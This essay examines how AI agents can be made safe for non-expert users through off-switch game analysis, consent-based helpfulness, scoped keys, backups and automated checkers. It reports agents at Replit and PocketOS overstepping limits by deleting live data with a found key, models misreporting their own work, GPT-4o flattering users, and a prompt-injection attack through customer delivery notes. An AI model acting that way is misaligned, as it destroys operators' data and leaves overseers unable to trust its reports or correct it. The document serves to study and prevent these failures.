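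Another reader argued that GPT-N might not be more careful than a human expert, because a program trained only to continue human writing would copy the carelessness of the people who wrote it. Suppose that 99% of those who could invent a fusion generator realise that it could be a bomb and keep quiet, while the other 1% write articles explaining how to build one. The program would imitate these careless inventors when asked for such an article, because they wrote all the existing ones. The argument applies less directly to current chatbots, because developers now train most models further to answer requests, but it shows how a model that learns from published work can miss the judgement of people who chose not to publish.

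### Is the problem the AI or the spread of the plans?

One reader thought the story was really about making dangerous technology available to everybody. GPT-N did what the user wanted and didn't try to take over the world, so in this reader's view it could be perfectly aligned and the world could still end through misuse. That would call for different remedies, such as keeping the weights of such models private, limiting what released models can do, and making them harder to retrain for weapons work.

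Wentworth has since accepted that the story would work about as well if the user had invented the generator without an AI system. His main point is that a system's ability to notice subtle problems has to grow with its ability to design things. A machine that can design something far beyond human understanding must also be able to work out whether the design will do what people intend.

The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. The user intended to get a cheap generator, and GPT-N gave him one. But he presumably also intended not to give warheads to strangers, and if "aligned" covers that intention too, GPT-N was not aligned.

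Controls on the spread of technology do not solve Wentworth's problem either, because someone still has to recognise what should not spread. One participant suggested letting only GPT-N's designers use it and having them ask it how to solve alignment. The reply was that restricting access is necessary, because otherwise anyone could ask for plans for a garage bomb, but not enough. A small group of well-meaning people could still ask for a generator without noticing that it could be used to make a bomb. They could also accept a plausible solution to alignment without knowing which questions would expose its faults.

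A weapon also requires materials, and the need for rare ones protects the public even after a design gets out. One sceptical reader mentioned a truck driver who had worked out the design of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources, and asked why such bombs were not going off everywhere. Another reader replied that the driver had no uranium core, so he had never built a nuclear weapon. Wentworth's scenario assumes there is no such protection, since anyone who can build the cheap generator already has what the bomb needs.

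### A substitute for table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a much smaller but real example. A 60-year-old man had read that table salt, sodium chloride, was bad for him and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide bought online. Three months later he arrived at a hospital with bromide poisoning, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and he soon developed hallucinations.

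The doctors did not have a record of his conversation, so nobody can be sure what he asked or how ChatGPT answered. When they asked an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, but not in food. The answer included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

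The doctors' test supports the premise that safety fails when it depends on users asking about dangers they do not suspect. It does not support the premise that the most valuable problems are beyond human understanding, because doctors have known about bromide poisoning for more than a century and a pharmacist could have warned the man. The case also does not show how often current chatbots leave out such warnings, because it involves one patient and the doctors tested an old model.

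Some more recent evidence suggests that users cannot foresee everything a request will involve. The programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to find the cause of a stray scroll bar in a web application. By Schneier and Raghavan's account, it opened browsers, wrote screenshot tools, made a page to reproduce the fault and started a local web server to collect measurements. It found the bug. These steps apparently did no harm, and Willison could recognise what the model had done, but a lay operator would have had to take it on trust.

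Schneier and Raghavan propose a measure, the Genie coefficient, of how far an AI system departs from what its user meant. Testers would place the system in a sealed-off copy of a real workplace, with tools it could misuse and tempting shortcuts. People would then judge whether it had done what a reasonable person would take the request to mean. More harmful failures would count more heavily, and a system could not score well by refusing every task or asking endless questions.

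The proposal covers systems that misread the request and systems that achieve the right goal by harmful means, such as breaking into an airline's database to book a sold-out flight. Most of its examples are hypothetical, and there is no agreed version of the test yet. Such a test should easily catch an Outcome Pump that blows up a building, but it could miss the fusion generator, because the user receives the machine he meant and the judges may not notice the bomb either.

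## Having the AI system judge on the user's behalf

A user cannot ask about a danger he does not suspect, so the AI system may have to raise it. Designers could have the system use its own judgement in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of the decision they leave to the user.

### One request, four responses

In its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all his files. Suppose he is a lay operator with two hundred icons on his screen. Most are old screenshots, but one folder with a meaningless name holds his accounting program's records. An AI agent could respond in four ways.

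| Response | What the agent does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Asks whether he wants to delete the files or sort them | It asks about the folder by name, and he has no idea what the folder is for |
| Warn | Tells him that deleting the folder would erase his accounts | It does not know this itself, or he clicks past the message |
| Refuse | Leaves the desktop alone | He deletes everything himself, including the folder |
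| Act on inferred wishes | Sorts everything into new folders and deletes nothing | The accounting program cannot find its records in their new place |

Asking the user works when he knows something the agent does not. For example, he knows whether he wants to keep the screenshots and can say so without understanding computers. Under OpenAI's rules, its models should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask where appropriate.

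A system can also restate the request in more detail before it starts. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding assistant that is asked for a to-do app and replies that it will write one in JavaScript and HTML that lets people add and delete items. A lay operator can check the features, but he can't judge the choice of programming languages.

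A warning is useful in the opposite case, when the agent knows something the user does not. The fusion user needed a warning. His request was clear, so asking what he meant would have changed nothing.

An agent that refuses a request protects the user from its own mistakes but not from what he does next. Acting on his inferred wishes saves him from answering questions, which is often what people want from an assistant, but gives him no chance to catch an error before the agent acts.

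### Checking that the user understands

In the discussion of *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, the AI researcher Abram Demski suggested a stricter rule, which he calls consent-based helpfulness. The system should act only if it is confident that the user wants something and understands what will follow. It would keep talking to the fusion user until he clearly understood what the generators could do to society and approved of it.

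Demski also considered a system that infers the user's values and works out that the user would not want a generator that put the world at risk. He worried that the system would be pursuing an approximation of those values and might score well by exploiting the errors in it. He also worried that the system would stop accepting correction if it became too confident, and that it could manipulate the user.

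Taken literally, the consent rule would stop a system from doing anything, since nobody understands all the consequences of an action. Demski discusses a household robot that goes out to buy bananas. Its walk to the shop disturbs the air and may change which cities hurricanes hit years later, but its owner can consent to the errand without knowing that. If the robot chose its route to make the hurricanes cause an economic collapse, it would need separate consent. Demski treats where to draw this line as an unsolved question. He also thinks it impractical to ask for explicit permission every time. A robot that knows its owner takes cream in his coffee should simply add it.

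One reader objected that people already consent to things they don't understand, such as website cookie notices. Another pointed out that if a system had really learned a user's values, it would respect his wish to make his own decisions anyway. Demski replied that the rule is a precaution in case the learning goes wrong. But he conceded that the robot still has to infer what its owner believes and wants, which may be at least as hard as learning his values.

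The rule protects people from their own ignorance but not from malicious users. A user who understood that the generator could become a bomb, and wanted that, would pass the test even though his neighbours had not consented.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine has a reason to accept correction. In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a person, where U can be positive or negative. The person knows U, but the robot has only a rough idea of it. The robot's sole aim is to do what is best for her, and it has three options:

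- act at once and bypass the off switch, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- wait while she either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0

Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the robot waits and lets a person stop the action when it is bad, and she judges correctly, the average rises by 2, to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

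Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the person always judges correctly, the gain from waiting, compared with the robot's next best option, is

min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)},

where P is a probability and E an average. The first term is the benefit that the robot would give up by switching itself off, here 9. The second is the harm it would do by acting regardless, here 2. Neither can be negative, so waiting never costs anything, and it helps whenever the robot thinks that both good and bad outcomes are possible.

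A robot that is certain of what a person wants gains nothing by waiting for that person to decide. If it also believes the person might choose wrongly, it does better to ignore their decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore want machines to be unsure what people want, but only as unsure as the evidence justifies. A robot that is too uncertain keeps handing back decisions it could have made well, and the loss is greater when it has more options.

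### When the person judges badly

The theorem depends on a person who knows what is good for her. Let e be the chance that she judges wrongly, either by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e.

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 0.18.

| Chance of a wrong judgement (e) | Value of waiting | Value of acting at once |
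|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 7 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 7 |
| 18% | 7.0 | 7 |
| 30% | 5.7 | 7 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 7 |

In this example, the robot does better unsupervised than with a supervisor who is right 70% of the time. Most of her mistakes block good actions, because there are nine times as many good actions as bad ones.

Lay operators may approve whatever they do not understand, or they may stop a properly working machine because it makes an alarming noise. In this example, a person who approves everything leaves the value at 7, the same as with no switch. A person who catches every bad action but also stops a quarter of the good ones reduces it to 6.75.

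A robot that does not trust its supervisor may switch itself off instead of overriding her. If the bad outcome is −200 instead of −20, acting at once averages −11, so the robot's best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off. Waiting is worth 9 − 29e, where e is the supervisor's error rate, so it is better than switching off as long as e is below about 0.31. Above that, the robot should refuse the job. Whatever the stakes, the robot never gains by waiting for someone who is wrong more than half the time about both good and bad actions.

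Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived the general formula behind these sums, which allows different error rates for good and bad actions. They represent a person who errs as someone who sometimes tries to get the worst outcome for herself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, a 2025 reworking of the game, criticises this assumption as counterintuitive. The assumption doesn't change the sums, because with only two choices the wrong one is also the worst. But a designer needs to know why people err, since an explanation might help someone who doesn't understand the system but not someone who is drunk.

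Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used another model of error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. That may describe everyday choices, such as what to eat for lunch, but it does not describe a lay operator facing a hidden danger. The fusion user would have approved a catastrophic design as readily as a harmless one.

They also give an example closer to a lay operator, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think a responsible designer would not put a prominent off switch in front of such a passenger, because a toddler could hardly understand what was wrong with the driving. An adult who knows nothing about cars is a better supervisor, because she can see that the car is heading for a river even if she cannot judge the steering software.

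### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the person knows everything that the robot knows, which is the reverse of a lay operator's usual position. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In one of their examples, an agent helps a user delete files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows which version the deletion program suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

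| | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the program is worth 0. If the agent always waits and tells the user nothing, she should allow the program on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs the program for version 1.0 without waiting and waits only with the other program. So even a perfectly rational user can benefit from an agent that sometimes bypasses the switch.

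The agent does better still if it can talk with the user. If it asks which version she has, it can run the program only when the program suits that version, for an average of 2. It could also tell her which version the program suits and let her decide, with the same result. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can make the decision with no loss. In practice, a lay operator will often find it easier to read out a version number than to work out what a compatibility warning means.

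They also show that if the user knows nothing relevant that the agent does not, the agent loses nothing by never waiting. This does not by itself justify taking the off switch away from lay operators, because the proof assumes that the agent is working for exactly what the user wants, and people want an off switch partly in case it is not. Giving the user more information never makes the best possible result worse, but it can lead the best agent to wait less often, so educating users is not a guaranteed way to make an agent defer.

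Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, built a model around a lay operator. A warehouse supervisor with no background in robotics oversees a robot that fetches goods from shelves. The robot's sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, so a fast grab will probably bring down the stack. The supervisor cannot see this, and she puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%. To her, a safe grab is worth 430 on average and a hazardous one −840, so she expects

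0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

and would let the robot go ahead. Asking her costs 100. Since she would approve anyway, the robot does not ask, and it carries out the hazardous grab.

The failure disappears if she takes a question from the robot to mean that it has found a hazard, which she can do without understanding brackets. She then stops the grab, and the loss is 100 instead of 840.

This works only if the robot does not raise too many false alarms. With Tong's payoffs, the supervisor should stop a job when the chance of a hazard is above 430/1,270, or about 34%. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 job in 100 is hazardous, and that the robot warns about all of these and about a share f of the safe ones. The chance that a warning is genuine is

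0.01/(0.01 + 0.99f),

which is above 34% only if f is below about 2%. If the robot gives a false warning on more than about 1 safe job in 50, she would be right to ignore its warnings, even though it never misses a real hazard.

### When the agent is wrong about the user

An agent can also misjudge how good its own plans are. Suppose the robot in the off-switch game thinks the action has a 90% chance of being good, when the real chance is 50%. Acting at once is then worth −5. Letting a person who is wrong 30% of the time decide would raise that to +0.5, so the robot should wait for her. But using its own 90% estimate, the robot would go ahead without her.

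*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) found a similar weakness in robots that follow a person's inferred wishes instead of her orders. If such a robot has a correct model of the person and her orders are imperfect, it does better than a blindly obedient robot. In the long run, its advantage is largest with people who give the worst orders. But in simulations where the robot's model left out some of what the person cared about, it could do worse than a blindly obedient one. For example, an agent with no notion of privacy might treat an order to delete screenshots as a mistake and file them instead.

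Milli and colleagues suggest giving the robot a model with too many features rather than too few. They also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys and checks whether its model can explain its orders. If it often cannot, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They advise designers to err towards obedience for now. This is sensible while robots misunderstand people, but it does not help a user who gives a mistaken order.

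Designers could also make deference a goal in its own right, so that it doesn't depend on the robot's uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of built-in goals, including one for keeping the off switch working. ("Corrigible" means willing to let people correct it or switch it off.) The paper offers a proof that these goals guarantee deference in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. The user would still have to know when to press the switch.

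### Flattery and excessive caution

An agent that explains the consequences of a request can also influence the user's decision. If its developers train it to please users, it may tell users what they like to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of its release because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Flattery is a particular problem for lay operators, who may be unable to tell whether the model has checked their plan or is just agreeing with them.

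A consent rule is one reply to this objection, since a user whom the system has misled has not given informed consent. Developers can also write rules for how a model should give advice. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* includes draft rules under which the AI would point out an important ethical consideration the user had missed, without applying pressure or pushing an agenda. In the author's trials, leading models raised such considerations less often than the author wanted. The trials were informal and relied on one person's standard, so they are only weak evidence that models warn too little.

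A developer could avoid some of these problems by having its models refuse more often. Anthropic rejects this approach in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models. It considers unhelpfulness "never trivially 'safe'" and the risk of too much caution just as real as the risk of harm.

Refusing is also worse than giving a good warning. The man who replaced his table salt with bromide would have been safer with a refusal than with an answer that only listed bromide as a substitute, but he could still have found the idea elsewhere. Telling him that bromide was poisonous would have served him better.

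### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers face a similar trade-off when they decide how often an agent should stop and ask. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers separate tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. OpenAI shelved its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which includes an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra could do more without human help but was worse in two areas.

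OpenAI calls one of these areas "scope authorization". GPT-6.1 Astra would go ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. The other area was honesty, because the model did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. Reuters reported that the model had been due to appear in ChatGPT as well as in Codex, the company's coding tool, so its users would have included lay operators.

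For lay operators, each fault makes the other worse. An engineer whose agent has overstepped can check its records, but a lay operator depends largely on the agent's own account, which in this case was also unreliable. The findings come from OpenAI's own tests, but the company had little reason to exaggerate faults in a product it was about to release.

Jain said OpenAI had to balance keeping a model within scope against avoiding what it calls laziness, when a model gives up on a task because it meets some difficulty. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. A developer that rewards a model only for finishing tasks could easily teach it to treat a missing permission as another difficulty to get around. It is unclear whether that happened here.

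In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claim that the new model follows the user's directions more closely when making slides, documents and spreadsheets. Following directions for a document is a different skill from staying within scope, since an agent can produce the spreadsheet its user wanted and still open files it had no permission to touch.

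## Limiting what an AI agent can damage

An agent that stays within scope in every test can still misread a request later. Designers therefore also limit how much harm one wrong action can do, so that safety does not depend entirely on the agent's judgement. Most of the methods are older than AI, such as keeping copies of an office's accounts in another building.

A garden shop owner who knows nothing about programming might ask an AI agent to tidy up her customer database. It holds the addresses, orders and order notes of 4,000 customers, but many people appear twice and some moved away years ago. She can make the request in one sentence, but the work takes several steps, and each can go wrong in a different way.

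| Step | What the agent can reach | What can go wrong | Safeguard that does not need her understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting to the database | Whatever its key opens | The key also opens the accounts and the website | A key for customer records only |
| Merging duplicates | Live records | It merges two different people | A separate test copy |
| Deleting old entries | Records, and perhaps their backups | It deletes current customers | Delayed deletion, and backups its key cannot delete |
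| Reading customers' notes | Text written by strangers | It follows an instruction in a note | No way to send data out |
| Checking addresses with a paid service | The shop's money | It repeats the same checks all night | A spending limit set by the service |

In practice, the companies that make the agent and host the data have to put these safeguards in place before she types her request.

### A key that opens one drawer

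An agent gets into a database with a key, which programmers usually call a token. It is a long string of characters that works like a password. Each key has permissions that determine what anyone holding it can do. An agent tidying a shop's customer list needs to read and edit customer records, but it does not need access to the payroll or the shop's website, or the power to delete the whole database.

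A lay operator is unlikely to choose those permissions well. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2026) that people could give an agent more authority than they realise. He was discussing OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on its user's computer. It picks its own tools and chains them together, so one wrong permission can allow a long series of unintended actions. Users also have a reason to grant broad permissions because, as Krebs on Security (2026) observed, OpenClaw is most useful with complete access to a person's digital life.

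Designers can limit an agent's access on the user's behalf. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for people who do not program. It can open only the folders they give it. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, found that it ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. He approved of the product setting up this protection for people who had never heard of a "filesystem sandbox".

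If the shop owner saves a copy of her customer list in an empty folder and gives the agent access to only that folder, it cannot reach her tax returns, but it can still ruin the copy. In its announcement, quoted in AI Central's *Cowork*, Anthropic warned that Claude could delete local files if instructed to, and advised users to give "very clear guidance". An instruction to the operator is the weakest kind of safeguard. She may not realise that "tidy it up" leaves open whether the agent should remove customers from the list.

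### Eleven warnings in capital letters

In July 2025, an AI agent made by Replit, whose customers build software by describing what they want, deleted a customer's live database. The customer, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with the agent. According to SaaStr, the agent had been told not to change anything, including in eleven warnings written in capital letters. After some database searches returned no results, it ran commands that erased 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

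The agent then wrote that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin tried anyway and got the data back. A lay operator who believed the agent would have given up on recoverable data. SaaStr accuses the agent of having "lied", but also reports that it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may simply have been wrong. According to heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*, Lemkin said the data was real but the app was only a demo, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work.

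Replit used one database both for trying out changes and for the live app, without the safeguard of a separate test copy. Lemkin had not realised this. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a post that NDTV reproduced. Replit began giving each app two databases and keeping the agent out of the live one by default. It also made restoring data easier and announced a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the changes could enforce a complete freeze.

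If the garden shop's agent worked on a test copy, it could wreck the whole customer list and the shop's owner would lose only an afternoon. She cannot read database commands, but she could check the result by seeing that 4,000 customers had become 3,700 and looking up twenty regulars by name. The copy does not protect anyone's privacy, because it contains the same addresses. Somebody also has to apply the changes to the live database without losing orders that arrived in the meantime.

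An instruction is only more text for a model to process, so writing it in capital letters did not stop Replit's agent. The text can also be lost. In February 2026 Summer Yue asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and her instruction was lost. The agent deleted email and did not stop when she asked it to, according to messages that Willison (2026) reproduced. A key that let the agent read her mail but not delete it would have protected the inbox even without the instruction.

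One of OpenClaw's maintainers, who uses the name Shadow, told people who could not run a command line (control a computer by typing commands) that "this is far too dangerous a project for you to use safely". ARY News' *OpenClaw creates a social network for AI agents* reports that Shadow also advised the general public against using it for the time being. But anyone could download OpenClaw, so nothing enforced the advice.

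### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A test copy protects live data only if the agent has no key to the live data. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, discovered this on 24 April 2026. It was using a coding agent from the company Cursor, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, described the sequence:

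1. While working in the test environment, the agent ran into a problem with its login details.
2. It looked for another key and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that key to manage its web addresses.
3. The key also had full power over the company's account with Railway, which hosted its data.
4. The agent used the key to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold the live database.
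5. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The backups were on the same volume and disappeared too.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

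Railway later recovered all the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Abdelwahab explained that the company keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer asks for them. He said the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane had quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its ordinary backups. For the garden shop, the safest arrangement is a backup under a separate key that the agent never has.

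Railway already had a second safeguard, but the agent's command bypassed it. When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, they had 48 hours to cancel before the deletion took effect. When a program sent the same command directly, it took effect at once. Railway has since applied the delay to both. Abdelwahab recommends making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do, but Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed and that the easiest way to create a key produced the broadest kind. Either way, a software company ended up with a far more powerful key than it wanted, so a garden shop would have had little chance of choosing the right one.

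Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, a message listing the safety rules it had broken. The message is weak evidence of what went wrong, since a model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. But his main conclusion does not depend on it. He argues that rules in an agent's instructions are only advice, so the system that carries out the commands has to enforce them.

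### How long an undo has to last

A 48-hour delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake within 48 hours. PocketOS noticed immediately because everything stopped. The garden shop's mistakes would probably be harder to notice. If the agent merges two customers called Anne Smith, one of them may get the other's seed potatoes, and the shop won't find out until she complains.

Suppose that the chance of noticing such a mistake is the same every day, and that it takes ten days on average. The chance of noticing it within t days is then

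1 − e^(−t/10).

That gives about 18% for a two-day undo period, 50% for a week and 95% for thirty days. The ten-day average is invented, but the calculation shows why an undo period that is long enough for obvious failures can be far too short for subtle ones.

Restoring an old backup also removes every genuine change made since. If the shop restored a three-week-old backup to separate two merged customer records, it would lose three weeks of orders. A log of individual changes works better here, because someone can reverse one merge and leave everything else alone. The agent must not be able to edit the log.

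### An instruction in the delivery notes

The agent also has to read what customers write. Suppose someone orders a spade and types in the delivery notes that the assistant should email the full customer list to a certain address. A human clerk would see that the note came from a customer and ignore it. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it may mistake the material for instructions. Planting text to cause this mistake is called prompt injection. The text can also be in a document or on a web page, perhaps hidden as white letters on a white background.

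To catch the attack, the shop owner would have to read every note before the agent did, including text she could not see, or recognise an abnormal action while the agent was working. On its help page for Cowork, which Willison quotes, Anthropic advised people to keep the agent away from sensitive files, limit it to trusted sites and monitor it for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison thought it unfair to ask people who are not programmers to watch for such actions. He also credited Anthropic with honesty, because no company can guarantee that its filters will stop every future attack.

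A better protection for lay operators is to remove something the attack needs. In a summary of his talk *State of the Claw*, Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, identifies a dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to communicate with the outside. Stealing the customer list this way requires all three, while tidying it requires only the first two, apart from the address checks. If the host lets the agent contact only the address-checking service, the note about the spade might still lead the agent to damage some records, but the agent could not send the list to a stranger. This works only if the block holds, and in 2026 some agents reached outside systems during tests.

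### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Many agents show the user a command to approve or reject before each risky action. This does little to protect the shop owner, who has no basis for deciding whether a line of database code is safe.

Programmers rarely object either. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would approve just as many if 97% of the commands were safe, so this rate does not prove that users are careless.

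To test people's attention directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

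The testers had no files of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than people at work, but they also knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands when their own files were at stake, they would still miss most of them.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had explained the basic difficulty long before. It dealt mainly with process plants, where automatic controls ran the process and a person watched for trouble. Laboratory studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that monitoring for rare faults is "humanly impossible" and should go to an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making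 operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in installing automatic controls because they do the work better than the operator, then asking the operator to check them. The operator cannot repeat a fast computer's calculations as it runs, so he can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough, he has no sound basis for that either. Bainbridge worried that skilled operators would lose their skills through lack of practice, but the shop owner never had those skills.

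People stop looking at permission prompts, just as they stop watching a quiet control panel. Dangerous events are rare in both cases, but prompts show users too much activity rather than too little. OpenClaw's developers write that prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them and that users switch them off within minutes. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of its users' interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks turned off.

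People seem to think more carefully about approving a whole plan than a single action. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger. Still, a shop owner can understand a plan to merge customers who share an email address without deleting anyone, and can reject it.

### A second model that checks the first

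Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that take only seconds. Anthropic's auto mode, which replaces most permission prompts, also responds automatically. A separate AI model checks risky commands before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The agent then has to find a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the ordinary prompts return. Auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced plans to extend it to most Claude apps, whose users include lay operators.

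The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a bad decision, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic also describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are versions of a program). The agent tried to delete versions on a shared server. The request was as vague as the shop owner's "tidy it up", and the user may have meant only the copies on his own computer, so auto mode would block the deletion.

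Auto mode was given the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the paid testers and blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so adding human review would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed and about 15% of those it blocked. As with two safety switches in a warhead, a designer could not assume that the two checks would fail independently.

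Auto mode did somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 agent actions that had gone further than the user wanted, all from its own employees' sessions. It missed about nine of them (17%), though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. This could be a particular problem for lay operators, who often do not know what they need to forbid.

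That version also blocked 0.4% of ordinary commands. At those rates, if 10 in every 10,000 commands were dangerous, the check would stop about eight of them, along with about 40 harmless ones. Blocking the harmless ones does little harm because the agent can usually find another way, whereas asking about every command would interrupt the user 10,000 times.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No runs succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% of runs succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar automatic reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated. Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent, and if the sample is counted as 72 scenarios, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Real attackers can also keep inventing new scenarios.

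Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems. The shop owner cannot do this because she does not understand the actions. She needs the limited-access key, the test copy and the separate backup in addition to the checking model, because they still work when that model is wrong.

### What nobody can take back

Backups can restore records, but they cannot undo a sent message. If the agent emails all 4,000 customers to confirm their details and puts every address in the "To" line, the customers will see each other's addresses, and the shop owner cannot reverse that. Published information is just as hard to retrieve. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude tried to post a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to one of the company's internal drives failed. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If the report had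 been posted, deleting the page would not have removed any copies people had already made.

The delay has to come before actions like these take effect. The shop's email service could hold the agent's emails in an outbox until the next day and send no more than, say, twenty an hour. Neither measure requires anyone to know why the agent is sending them.

A spending limit works in a similar way. Suppose each address check costs 2 pence, so checking all 4,000 customers costs £80. If a fault makes the agent repeat the checks at ten a second, it will spend £720 an hour, or £5,760 over an eight-hour night. A limit of £100 lets the agent finish the job and caps the loss at £100, whatever the fault. The bank or the address service has to enforce the limit, because the agent might be able to change a limit in its own settings.

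Limits on quantity do not help when a single action can do the damage, such as sending one email with the whole customer list attached. The outbox gives the shop owner a chance to catch that email. She may not understand how the agent produced it, but she can see that it is addressed to somebody she has never heard of.

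## Testing with people who have no training

The shop owner can catch a suspicious email in her outbox only if she looks there. To find out whether she will, a designer has to watch people like her use the product. Medical researchers have long run such tests. Two products that give lay people medical expertise, the automated defibrillator and the AI chatbot, have had very different results in them.

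### A shock the rescuer cannot give by mistake

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart muscle quivers instead of beating and pumps almost no blood. A strong electric shock can stop the quivering and let a normal rhythm return, but the chance of success falls with every minute of delay. An automated external defibrillator (AED) lets a bystander give the shock before an ambulance arrives.

1. The rescuer switches the device on, and it plays spoken instructions.
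2. He sticks two pads to the patient's bare chest. The pads pick up the heart's electrical signal and can also deliver the shock.
3. A program measures features of the signal, such as its speed, size and regularity, and decides whether a shock could help.
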